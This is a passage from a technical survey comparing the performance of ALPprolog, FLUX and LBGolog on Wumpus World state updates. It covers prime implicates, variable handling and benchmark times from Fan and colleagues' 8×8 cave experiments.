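On the largest grid, ALPprolog took 28 minutes with the small model and FLUX took eight and a half hours, about 19 times as long. With the big model, ALPprolog took 43 minutes and FLUX took three and a half days, 119 times as long. The extra facts in the big model multiplied FLUX's time by ten but ALPprolog's by only 1.6. *ALPprolog* attributes this to the sorted lists, which avoid some of the searching FLUX has to do.

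Both programs slowed considerably as the cave grew. Going from 16×16 to 32×32 quadruples the number of squares and roughly quadruples the number of actions. In the small model, the time per action rose about elevenfold in ALPprolog and twelvefold in FLUX. Sorting the lists thus made every run faster but did little to change how the time grows with the size of the cave.

Both programs use the fluent calculus and update the state after each action, so neither the axioms nor the direction of reasoning can explain the difference between them. The knowledge they store is the same as well. Drescher points out that when all facts concern particular objects, the constraint solver in FLUX also ends up with exactly the prime implicates.

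The remaining differences between the programs are how they arrange this knowledge and which rules they use to process it. The test does not separate the effects of these two differences. FLUX uses general constraint rules that can also handle variables, while ALPprolog uses simpler list operations, so some of the difference in speed may be due to FLUX's generality.

FLUX is more general than ALPprolog and can use a third model, which describes the cave with variables, as in Thielscher's original agent. *ALPprolog* found that FLUX with this model was slightly faster than the ALPprolog system on the small model. Rewriting the state description therefore made up for a more than tenfold difference in speed, with the same solver and the same kind of axiom.

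### What this implies about Golog

Drescher also uses the results to reconsider why Golog was slow on the office-cleaning robot. Thielscher had attributed this partly to prime implicates, because reasoning with them can take exponential time. But ALPprolog uses prime implicates too, and its times grew no faster than those of FLUX. Golog's other disadvantage, reasoning back to the start, is therefore the more likely cause.

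The argument holds only for domains where sensor readings produce few prime implicates, as they do in the cave and the office building. In a domain that produced exponentially many, ALPprolog would have to store them all. Drescher did not time ALPprolog against Golog in the Wumpus World. ALPprolog ran faster than FLUX and scaled about as well, and he inferred its advantage over Golog from that.

### A situation calculus program that updates

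Fan, Cai and colleagues (2012), in *A First-Order Interpreter for Knowledge-Based Golog with Sensing*, built LBGolog, a version of Golog that updates its knowledge after every action, using the forgetting method for local-effect actions. The programmer supplies the conditions γ+ and γ− for each fluent.

The agent's knowledge may include general statements with variables, which can cover infinitely many objects. Fan and colleagues first programmed the update and query methods to work on these statements directly, but this was inefficient, so they replaced the variables with names. Objects not yet mentioned share a few placeholder names, as many as there are variables in the longest general statement. In one of their examples, two statements about blocks become nine without variables. If a later action involves a new block, the program copies the statements about a placeholder and substitutes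 the new block's name.

LBGolog ran faster without the variables, but FLUX ran faster with them, so whether a short general statement saves time depends on the rules that process it.

Fan and colleagues tested LBGolog on 3,000 random 8×8 caves for each of five pit probabilities. The moves and times are averages over all 3,000 caves, including those that the agent could not explore at all:

| Chance of a pit | Caves impossible to explore | Caves where the agent found the gold | Moves | Seconds per run |
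|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 695 | 1,412 | 33 | 0.670 |
| 15% | 917 | 890 | 22 | 0.430 |
| 20% | 1,171 | 567 | 14 | 0.254 |
| 30% | 1,581 | 263 | 6 | 0.112 |
| 40% | 1,924 | 182 | 3 | 0.064 |

The runs get shorter as the number of pits increases because the agent gets stuck sooner. The time per move stays at about 0.02 seconds. That time includes calls to a separate planning program, which finds routes through squares the agent has already visited.

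These figures show that a program with successor-state axioms and incomplete knowledge can update its state quickly. They do not show whether LBGolog is faster than FLUX or ALPprolog, because the experiments used different caves, strategies and computers. Fan and colleagues also wrote the core of their program in C, which usually runs faster than Prolog.

Part of this speed comes from limiting the inferences that LBGolog makes. It removes an alternative from a disjunction when that alternative turns out to be false, but it does not reason by cases. This is enough for pits, since (80) becomes Pit(3,1) as soon as the agent knows that (2,2) is safe.

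LBGolog can fail to find the Wumpus even when the agent's knowledge determines where it is. When the agent has smelled a stench at both (2,1) and (1,2), its knowledge can be stored as three separate statements: the Wumpus is in (2,2) or (3,1), it is in (2,2) or (1,3), and it is not in both (3,1) and (1,3). Together these imply that the Wumpus is in (2,2), because otherwise it would have to be in both of the other squares. But no single statement rules out a particular square, so LBGolog has nothing to shorten and does not find the Wumpus. Prime implicates would include the answer, because a program computes them by combining such statements. Vassos and Sardina's program can find the Wumpus in two rounds of crossing off squares.

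LBGolog's actions belong to one of the classes for which Claßen and Liu bounded the size of the updated description in 2026, but a bound on size does not predict run times.
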